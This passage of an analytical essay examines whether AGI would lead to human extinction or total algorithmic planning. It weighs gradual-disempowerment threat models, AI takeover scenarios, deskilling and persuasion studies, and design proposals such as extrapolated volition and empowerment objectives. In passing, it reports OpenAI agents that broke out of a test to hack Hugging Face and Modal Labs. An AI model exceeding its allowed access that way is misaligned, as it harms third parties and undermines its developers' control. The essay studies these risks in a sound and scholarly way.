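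The best argument for the planner is that people can use their freedom in ways that leave them with less of it. A man who drives home drunk may lose the use of his legs, and a gambler may lose the savings that would have let him leave a job he hated. Krook himself cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If a ban on human driving prevented even half of the serious injuries, many people would keep abilities and options they would otherwise have lost, and anyone who values autonomy has to count that gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Sarah Conly's doubts about giving so much weight to people's capacity to decide when systematic biases distort how they use it. Since this capacity also varies from person to person, a blanket rule against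 protecting people from themselves looks hard to defend.

Krook answers that mistakes simply come with being human. That dismisses the problem too quickly, because many mistakes harm other people, including the pedestrian whom the drunk driver hits.

A better answer starts from the ways in which people can contest the authorities they already rely on. The patient with pneumonia can ask for a second opinion or change doctors, and she can sue if the treatment harms her. Drivers can't individually opt out of the traffic laws, but they can appeal against a fine and vote for a party that promises to change the limit. So the familiar examples justify relying on a planner that people can challenge, and they give no support to a guardian they can't. (Custom is the weakest example. Where a village can ruin anyone who defies its customs, it already does to people what opponents of AGI fear from a machine.)

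The argument about self-destructive choices also justifies only partial planning. A planner can take a drunk man's car keys without choosing whom he marries. To justify making that choice for him, one would have to show that his own choice was likely to destroy more of his future options than the planner's interference would, and that the planner knew this.

An arrangement can be revocable even if ending it takes time. Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and asks him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. For those 24 hours the friend can refuse him a drink, but he isn't at the friend's mercy, because he made the arrangement and can end it. People could give an AI authority on the same terms. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to bring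 their immediate actions into line with their own higher goals, and "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for them. The paper favours AI that helps people flourish, but warns that such AI could slide into paternalism if it nudged users towards hidden values and called this benevolent. Consent alone doesn't remove that danger, since a persuader could also talk people into consenting.

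### When help becomes a loss of autonomy

People can keep their autonomy while usually following a better planner's advice. They lose it when they can no longer refuse the help or withdraw from it without unreasonable hardship, when the planner secretly shapes what they want, or when it leaves them nothing important to choose. They also lose it when they have relied on the planner for so long that they couldn't manage without it, because their right to stop is then of no practical use. None of these conditions holds on the oracle's first day, but people could come to depend on it in this last way even if its code never changed.

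None of the four accounts supports Krook's premise in the form he needs. Krook borrows from Frankfurt's account, but it fits the premise worst, because on that account a woman who wholeheartedly wants an AGI to guide her would be acting of her own free will. Pettit's account explains how a benevolent machine could make people unfree, but only once they cannot check its power. Mill would see a loss of autonomy even earlier, with the oracle. But on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he counts autonomy as "one of the elements of well-being", so a large enough gain in the other elements could make up for losing some of it. Raz likewise treats autonomy as only part of a good life.

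Kantians come closest to treating autonomy as something no benefit can outweigh, because they regard it as the source of all moral value. But Kant meant the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Marta would keep that capacity if a planner chose her job and flat, since she could still decide whether to lie to a patient.

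## Whether people and institutions would hand over their decisions

Marta, the nurse with an AI adviser, can ignore its advice when she starts using it. Ten years later, she may have lost the habit of deciding, or her bank and her hospital may have begun to follow the same advice. Total algorithmic planning would most plausibly come about without force, through many small decisions to delegate that each seemed sensible to the person or institution making them.

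### One person's decisions

Suppose Marta chooses well 70% of the time and the adviser 90%. Over 1,000 decisions, she would get 700 good outcomes by herself and 900 by following the adviser. Delegating is also better for any single decision, because it gives her a 90% chance of a good outcome instead of 70%.

This counts only outcomes. If a good outcome is worth 1 to Marta, and making the choice herself is worth *v*, she does better by deciding for herself when

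0.7 + *v* > 0.9,

which means when *v* is more than 0.2. For a phone contract, *v* is probably close to zero. For a marriage it may be far above 0.2, since many people would rather choose a husband badly than have a good one assigned to them. If Marta keeps 100 decisions of this kind and delegates the other 900, she gets 70 + 810 = 880 good outcomes, only 20 fewer than if she had delegated everything. Someone who values choosing can therefore take most of the benefit of an adviser and stay well short of the complete delegation that Krook predicts.

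Loss of skill complicates this. Suppose that each decision Marta delegates lowers her own success rate by 0.02 percentage points, because she gets less practice. After 1,000 decisions her rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, which does her no harm as long as the adviser keeps working. But if the company behind it then closes and she has another 2,000 decisions to make, she will get 1,000 good outcomes instead of 1,400. The loss of 400 is twice what she gained by delegating. It would have been hard to see coming, because each delegated decision immediately raised her chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points and lowered it by only 0.02 points for each later decision she made alone.

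The company may never close, and Marta might recover her skill with practice. But losing that skill makes each further delegation look better than the last.

| Marta's own success rate | Good outcomes gained by delegating 1,000 decisions | What choosing must be worth for her to keep a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 200 | More than 0.2 |
| 60% | 300 | More than 0.3 |
| 50% | 400 | More than 0.4 |

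The adviser also only has to choose better than Marta would on her own to be worth using. If its success rate dropped to 60%, she would gain by leaving if she still chose well 70% of the time, but she would be right to stay if her own rate had fallen to 50%. The adviser's owner could let the service deteriorate, or tilt the advice towards products that pay a commission, and its most dependent users would still have no better option.

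Unlike Marta, a bank gets no satisfaction from choosing. Unless the law or its customers require a human loan officer, its *v* is zero, so it has a reason to delegate as soon as an AI picks loans slightly better or more cheaply than its staff. Even if Marta decides for herself whether to open a bakery, an AI may decide whether she gets the loan.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this from banks to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need human work and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, through votes, strikes and what they buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think most of us underestimate how much this need keeps the systems serving people, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

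The economy is the simplest case. A woman can buy coffee on her way to work because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. An AI that can do nearly all intellectual work could do many of the new tasks as well. Wages would then stop being people's main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

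This might not look like decline at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Early wage growth is therefore compatible with their argument, but isn't evidence for it.

A state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might behave similarly. Even a dictator has to worry that police officers will refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but he would not have that worry if machines did the policing.

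Culture, by which Kulveit and colleagues mean beliefs and customs as well as art, has so far needed people to pass it on. A belief can harm those who hold it and still spread, but one that ruins whole communities tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and read and repeated each other's work, a harmful belief could keep spreading without a healthy human community to sustain it.

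Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these systems would correct each other, for example by the state looking after people who had lost their jobs. First, those with influence in one system can use it to gain influence in another. Tobacco companies spent their profits on changing laws and attitudes to smoking, and an AI company could use its wealth to weaken the rules that limit it. Second, all of these systems face similar incentives to adopt AI. Companies want profits, states want to keep up with their rivals, and individuals want the help, so there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others.

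The third reason is that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody a generous income. People can still buy things, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their work. If it later cuts the payments, they can't threaten to strike, so the payments are secure only if people have enough political power to protect them. Such an income may still be the right policy, since people without wages need money from somewhere.

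Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people from losing power, even if it seems safer than relying on a government. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of England's landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to industrialists. The comparison is mildly encouraging for people's survival, because the aristocrats generally still had enough to eat after they lost their dominance.

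### How this could happen without a takeover

According to the argument, people could lose control of decisions even if no machine seizes power or has goals its owners didn't intend. The bank's system reduces bad loans, the tax office's system finds fraud, and the army's system reacts to missiles faster than a general could. A manager who refuses to use such systems loses business or promotion to one who uses them. Aligning each AI with its developers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this loss of control, because each system can be aligned with the institution that runs it while the institutions together respond less and less to what people want.

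The argument about the loss of human decision-making therefore doesn't depend on instrumental convergence or the difficulty of specifying human values, and a good reply to the paperclip story doesn't refute it. But it does rest on a demanding premise, that machines will become better or cheaper than people at almost everything institutions need. If people remained essential to even a few important kinds of work, those who did that work could still bargain, as a small number of air traffic controllers can today.

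Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over a much larger economy that machines run mostly for other purposes. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs.

A household can move from the first to the second while its income is rising. Suppose its income grows by 2% a year, but machines bid for land and energy and push up the price of food by 7% a year. After 20 years the household has 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49 times as much money, and food is 1.07²⁰ ≈ 3.87 times as expensive, so it can buy only 1.49/3.87, or about 38%, as much food as before. National output could grow very fast throughout. If this continued, or if higher-paying customers led businesses to stop maintaining the farms and water systems that people need, most people could die without anyone having decided to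 kill them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of much the same route, from AI that replaces workers to people who can't afford to survive. It takes the scenario from earlier work, so it adds little independent support.

Extinction is the weakest part of the argument. An economy rich enough to price people out of food could also feed them all with a tiny fraction of its output, much as Christiano argued that a powerful AI could spare humanity using almost none of its resources. But someone has to be able to direct that fraction to feeding people. A single AI that had taken over could decide to do so. In the gradual scenario, a data-centre company that gave up farmland out of pity might be outcompeted by one that didn't, so slight concern spread across many competitors may achieve nothing. A government that could still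 tax and regulate all of them could easily solve the problem. Extinction therefore also requires governments to have stopped serving people for long enough that nobody rescues the survivors.

In 2024, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put the chance of extinction by roughly this route at 50%, in addition to other dangers from AI. He expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050 in most such cases. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own. Critch's figure is a personal judgement, like Hubinger's 10%, and deserves the same caution.

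### What people already ask chatbots to decide

To observe an irreversible loss of human decision-making, researchers would have to watch people try to regain control of decisions they had handed over and fail. No study has done this. Existing research measures dependence, declining skill and other things that might lead to such a loss.

The largest study of dependence is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and classify the conversations. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their life:

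- It could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user could leave moral judgements to Claude.
- The user could leave actions that express personal values to Claude, such as what to say to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be 76,000.

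The rates differ widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending, and the users appeared to send these messages almost word for word. Many people would say that *v* is high for such decisions, which counts against the hope that users will delegate only decisions like choosing a phone contract.

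These cases are only "potential" because Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what the users valued or did next. They found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted, such as someone acting on a conspiracy theory, in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of those users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell the chatbot. But users who regret sending a drafted message have noticed the problem and may well write the next one themselves.

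Among conversations on which users chose to give feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in who gives feedback, so it isn't clear that Claude's users as a whole became more dependent. Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train chatbots on these ratings, they may be rewarding behaviour that makes people dependent. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that many people may simply like to defer, in which case a company that discouraged deference might lose customers to one that didn't.

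The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became unable to manage without Claude. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured.

### Whether unused skills come back

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go if she has satellite navigation. Marta's declining success rate is more worrying because she needs her judgement to tell whether the adviser still deserves her trust.

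The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software. They compared only examinations performed without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews these results.

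A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, particularly for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. But the study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods: 62% were women in the first and 55% in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences and still found an effect, though Zhou thinks others probably remain. Budzyń's team also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but by an amount that chance could explain, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

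*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm its finding. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

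| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. Neither group was significantly worse after losing it than before getting it.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might regain the lost skill once they stop using AI. If so, the loss wouldn't make them permanently dependent on it.

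The Norwegian study isn't precise enough to establish this. Its margin of error is consistent with a drop of as much as 24% in experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth. That would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. Both studies also concern doctors who had learned the skill before they had the software. A doctor who had used AI since her first day of training would have no earlier skill to recover, and a society in which nobody learned to work without AI would have nobody to teach it. Neither study could observe these effects, which would take a generation to appear.

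### Persuasion and the work of an AI company

AI might also influence whether people want their decisions back. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasion conversations in their careers. The AI changed people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In other experiments, it was also more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters.

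The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. Afterwards, people rated the AI higher on all seven techniques that Hackenburg and colleagues thought might lead to donations, including giving information about the issue and explaining what a donation would achieve. Persuading people with facts is usually fine, and may leave them better able to decide. The experiment took place in writing, which may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage if they normally worked face to face.

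The result makes Kulveit and colleagues' worry about culture more credible, since whoever controls such a system could use it to defend the system's role. But it measures how much people's views changed after a conversation. They could still change their minds again after talking to somebody else, unless nearly everything they read came from the same source.

These three lines of research concern individuals, but there is also some evidence about institutions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

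That is very fast delegation at a company whose staff warn about losing control, and it fits the claim that competition drives institutions to delegate. But there are good reasons not to extrapolate from it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and an AI company is likely to adopt AI sooner than a hospital or a court. The figure also shows who leads the work, but not how hard it would be for people to take it back. As long as Anthropic's researchers could do the work themselves, more slowly, the company could reverse the change within weeks. It would have to switch Claude off for a while to find out whether they still could.

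### Jedlička's objection

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios omit the self-correcting effects that occur when technology changes a society, in which harm provokes people to resist and their resistance slows or reverses the change. The scenarios include only self-reinforcing effects, such as rich companies buying weaker regulation and becoming richer. He argues that they therefore show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which history gives us little reason to expect.

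The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. He expects some people to defend AI because their jobs or friendships depend on it, others to form movements against it, and serious conflict between the two groups.

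Jedlička also expects results to differ between countries because their institutions differ. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tight control over its companies. He thinks such differences are more likely than the global and permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

If enough people believe that AGI will take away their influence, they may stop it before it can. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that comes from expecting a technological one. Coxon's posts, which have 100 million views, show how quickly such an expectation can spread, though viewing posts is still far from such a break.

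Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is partly unfair. They ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they suggest several ways to intervene, from taxes on AI revenue to limits on what AI may own. They expect resistance and give reasons why it might fail, including that AI could help a state predict and suppress a revolt. Jedlička's complaint that they treat conflict only briefly is more justified. They also say little about what happens if resistance succeeds in some countries and fails in others.

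Some of his evidence also weakens his case. The Luddites lost, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He cites Parliament's choice of a standard width for Britain's railway tracks in 1846 to show that politics can settle the course of a technology. But the example also shows how hard it is to undo a choice once everybody has built around it. He cites research finding that people who feel they are losing a freedom try to restore it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, however, users tended to approve of the conversations that put their independence at risk, perhaps because they didn't feel they were losing anything.

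Jedlička accepts that resistance may fail, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could lose control permanently even if they lived at peace with AI. He concludes that there are many more possible futures than the gradual scenarios suggest, and that some of them end in disempowerment.

### Whether resistance would last

A very simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *d* be the share of important decisions that AI makes. Suppose that each year competition adds 0.5 × *d* × (1 − *d*) to that share, so that delegation spreads fastest when about half of all decisions have already gone. Suppose also that people take back a fifth of the delegated decisions each year. The change in a year is then

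0.5 × *d* × (1 − *d*) − 0.2 × *d*.

This is zero when *d* is 0.6, so delegation rises to 60% and stops there. The result is a society that uses a great deal of AI and stays in balance, which Jedlička thinks is possible.

Now suppose that people's ability to take decisions back shrinks as they lose influence, so that the last term becomes 0.2 × *d* × (1 − *d*). The change in a year is then 0.3 × *d* × (1 − *d*), which stays positive until *d* reaches 1. People resist just as hard at the start as in the previous version, but AI ends up making every important decision. The numbers are invented, but the outcome depends on whether resistance stays as strong when people have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic mainly because they think it wouldn't.

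Competition is a large part of that reason, because those who resist can fall behind. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One delegates freely to AI and grows by 10% a year, while the other insists on human decisions and grows by 3%. After 20 years the first economy is 1.10²⁰/1.03²⁰ ≈ 3.7 times as large as the second. The cautious country is richer than it was, but its share of their combined output has fallen from a half to about 21%. If the two are military rivals, its government will find it very hard to keep insisting on human decisions. Coxon described the same pressure among AI companies.

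But those who resist lose out to competitors only if the competitors are free to carry on. A single film studio that promised not to replace its writers might lose money, but a union that negotiates with all the major studios can impose the same rule on each of them, and a national law can impose it on every company in the country. A country that grows more slowly because it resists may also be left in peace, as many small and poor countries are. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed within a country whose government still answers to its citizens, and least likely to succeed between hostile states, where no common authority can make both sides slow down.

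Several observations would favour Kulveit and colleagues:

- Labour's share of national output falls far below its long-standing level, and the people who lose their wages also lose political influence.
- Governments that get more of their revenue from AI companies become less responsive to voters.
- Companies or countries that restrict AI lose ground to those that don't, and then drop the restrictions.
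- Institutions try to return decisions to people and find that they no longer can.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking some of this, for example by measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and by measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital.

Jedlička's view would gain support if restrictions on AI lasted for years despite competition from less restricted rivals, if countries' policies diverged and stayed different, or if institutions took back decisions after things went wrong and kept them. Protests alone would be weak evidence, since both sides expect them.

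Even a lasting reversal is weaker evidence that people can take decisions back from AI if it happens early. A hospital that drops an AI system in 2026 still has doctors who trained without one, and a government that restricts AI today still needs its citizens' taxes. Success under those conditions doesn't show that people could do the same once hospitals had no such doctors and governments no longer needed the taxes. A failed reversal today would be more informative than a successful one, because people would have been unable to take a decision back even while institutions still needed them.

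## Whether the two outcomes are the only ones

The combined argument divides AGIs into those that care about people and those that don't, and any AGI must be one or the other. But an indifferent AGI can take what people need, and a caring one can run their lives, only if nobody can stop it. Both outcomes therefore depend on who has control as well as on the AGI's goals, and either can vary without the other.

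### Four cases

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The system does what its owners want, good or bad | A guardian that its makers wanted; institutions that nobody can redirect; a powerful machine that leaves people free |
| Misaligned | A fault that people can find and correct | Resource conversion; survival without influence; a guardian that its makers didn't want |

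Resource conversion belongs in the bottom right cell, but so do milder outcomes. An AI that had taken power might spare people because keeping them alive would use so few of its resources. They could then live in good health but have no say over anything important. Neither warning covers this outcome, because people wouldn't be extinct and nobody would be planning their days for them.

Total algorithmic planning is harder to place in the table. A guardian may be aligned or misaligned, depending on what its developers wanted. The version run by institutions belongs in the top right cell. Rulers who plan other people's lives through AI keep control themselves, so their version belongs in the top left cell. The table treats control as kept if anybody can still stop the system, but that doesn't help a woman who can't build boats because a minister has decided against it.

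A machine that nobody could stop might also leave people alone to live as they liked. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an essay against building AGI, accepts that a world with many powerful, uncontrolled AIs might be good for people, but objects that it would no longer belong to them.

The bottom left cell may already have an example. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The agents had done something OpenAI didn't intend, but OpenAI could still stop and correct them. Its control was only partial, though, because it hadn't been able to keep the agents inside the test.

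So the two outcomes are not the only ones. A defender of the argument could reply that the left-hand column describes only a stage, because people who control AI today may lose that control later. This reply works only if control doesn't get easier over time. Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of losing control for good. Over 50 years, the chance that they lose it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But if the yearly chance halves every ten years as people get better at controlling AI, the total never rises much above 33%.

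### Whether a caring machine must override people

The combined argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a machine that cares about people must override their choices. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example that makes this doubtful. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knew this and wanted to help could advise him to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, or hand him box B. They could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

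All six are attempts to help Fred, and several of them leave the choice to him. Concern leads to total planning only if the machine, like the guardian, gives little or no weight to people's choosing for themselves. Some machines might be like that, but disregarding people's choices isn't part of what caring means.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI guidance to rest on consent, but they add that an AI can respect people's choices without satisfying every preference, however unwise.

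In one hard case, Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred tells it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred by granting the wish and shooting him. A caring machine probably should refuse. But refusing to do something for Fred is different from stopping him from doing it himself, and stopping one fatal mistake is very different from choosing his job.

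### Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes

Three proposals are meant to build this respect for choice into a machine's goals. In one, Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's *decision* from their *volition*. If Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, his decision is to take box A but his volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start from the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes agree. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled preference of 60%.

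The proposal protects choice partly by leaving options open where nobody can predict what humanity will decide. The proposal also requires much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

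A machine looking for wishes that most of humanity shares would probably find none about whether one woman should build boats. But it could still override what people want now in favour of what they might come to want. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve and claims that he wants to protect others. The machine finds that he is acting from hatred and would be horrified by the decision if the hatred faded, so it doesn't count the murder as part of his volition. That seems right for murder, but the same reasoning would let a machine set aside any decision that it expected a wiser version of the person to regret.

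Yudkowsky recognises this danger when people try to help each other. He thinks a friend should stop extrapolating Fred's wishes at the point where Fred would no longer readily agree, because people are too inclined to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. He doesn't hold machines to the same rule. People might therefore protest against a decision that the machine attributed to their own deeper wishes, with no way to check whether it was right. He admits that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so, since the procedure could model Fred as a potted plant and interpret the waving of the leaves.

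### Russell's uncertain machines

Stuart Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are. In a formal version of this, the *assistance game*, the machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them. Because the machine is uncertain, it has a reason to let the person decide.

Suppose a machine could sign a lease on a bakery for Marta, the nurse. It thinks there is an 80% chance that she would be glad, which it values at 10, and a 20% chance that she would hate it, which it values at −20. Signing without asking has an expected value of

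0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the machine asks and she knows what she wants, she will say yes when the lease is worth 10 and no otherwise. The expected value of asking is then 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine does better by asking, even if it places no value on her choosing for herself.

This protection has limits. If Marta makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, asking is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*.

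When *e* is more than a third, this is less than 4, and the machine signs without her. It also has less reason to ask her as it becomes more certain of what she wants. The protection may therefore be weakest with a machine that knows people extremely well, the kind total algorithmic planning would require.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that an assistance game assumes people have true preferences that a machine could identify. They cite work arguing that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably identify them. A machine might then become confident about preferences that Marta no longer has, or that she acquired only because of its advice.

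### Making people's power the goal

Heitzig and Potham would have the machine ignore what people actually want. It would instead try to preserve and increase their ability to achieve a wide range of things they *might* want. For each possible goal, it estimates *C*, the chance that a person would achieve it, reduced if it would take a long time. With the parameter value they consider natural, that person's power is

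log₂(sum of *C*² over all possible goals).

Someone who could achieve either of two goals for certain would have log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. The formula squares each probability to give reliable options more weight, so someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals would have log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

The machine then combines everyone's power in a way that gives most weight to people who have little. Suppose Marta and her neighbour can each achieve any of four goals for certain, so each has 2 bits. In the simplest version of the formula for two people, their combined power is

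−log₂(2⁻² + 2⁻²) = 1.

If Marta loses two of her goals, her power falls to 1 bit. Even if her neighbour became almost all-powerful, their combined power would stay below 1, so no gain to the neighbour could make up for Marta's loss. A machine with this objective would be a poor tool for anyone who wanted to rule everyone else.

It would also have no reason to stop Marta from opening a bakery just because she would be happier as a nurse. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would want to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. But they base this argument on simplified situations and leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

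The machine needs a model of how people would behave given a particular goal. If the model wrongly predicts that Marta would give up on a bakery within a month, the machine will treat the loss of that option as minor. The formula also gives all possible goals equal weight. Depending on how the designers list them, Marta's measured power could rise if she lost the chance of a bakery but gained a choice of three new wallpapers. The machine might also have a reason to override the choice of a nun who wanted to take a lifelong vow, since the vow would leave her with fewer options.

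The three proposals show that a machine could be designed to benefit people without planning their lives, but not that anybody can reliably give a powerful machine these goals. Yudkowsky himself wrote that unless someone solves this technical problem, the designer's intentions would not affect the outcome.

### Aligned machines in the hands of a few

Aligning AGI could make another kind of catastrophe more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI might take over, while aligned AGI could give a few people unprecedented power over everyone else. Those people might use it to take control secretly, or to persuade the public to accept them as leaders. If many people had aligned AGI, any of them might try to subjugate the rest.

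A would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with a machine that pursues its own aims, so this sort of deliberate misuse requires a machine that is fairly well aligned with him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. But they think this trade-off depends on circumstances, and that some methods could in principle improve alignment without making misuse more likely.

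A simple calculation shows why a trade-off differs from a dilemma. Let *a* be the chance that an AGI is aligned, *t* the chance of a catastrophic takeover if it isn't, and *m* the chance of catastrophic misuse if it is. The total risk is

(1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *m*.

With *t* at 50% and *m* at 10%, raising *a* from 50% to 90% cuts the total risk from 30% to 14%, although most of the remaining risk comes from misuse. If *m* were 60%, the same change would increase the total from 55% to 59%. These numbers are invented, but in general, better alignment reduces the total risk as long as misuse of an aligned AGI is less likely than takeover by a misaligned one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend better governance and technical controls, which could lower *m* directly.

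Keep The Future Human adds that even a perfectly obedient AGI could lead to war. A country that saw a rival close to building one would expect a machine that either threatened everybody or gave the rival a weapon against it, so it might attack first. The chapter lists four ways the race could end: the competitors stop, one of them wins and stops the others, they destroy each other's capacity to continue, or they keep going until they build superintelligence. It concludes that only catastrophic conflict or victory for AI is realistic. But the essay itself recommends stopping, the first outcome on that list.

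### Good judgement or obedience

One way to prevent misuse might be to build an AI with good enough judgement to refuse to help a dictator. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested language models for conflicts between judgement and obedience. They wrote three constitutions, or sets of principles. The first described a virtuous agent, based on Aristotle's ethics, with a sense of its own worth and its own projects. The second described a subordinate agent that accepts goals set by humans, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave". The third was a standard list of helpful and harmless behaviour.

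To train the models, Del Pinal and colleagues started with harmful requests, such as how to steal from a grandfather's wallet. A language model wrote an answer to each, and a model following one of the constitutions criticised and revised it. The researchers then trained the target model on the revised answers. In some versions, they also included questions directly relevant to losing control of AI, such as whether the model ought to increase its intelligence.

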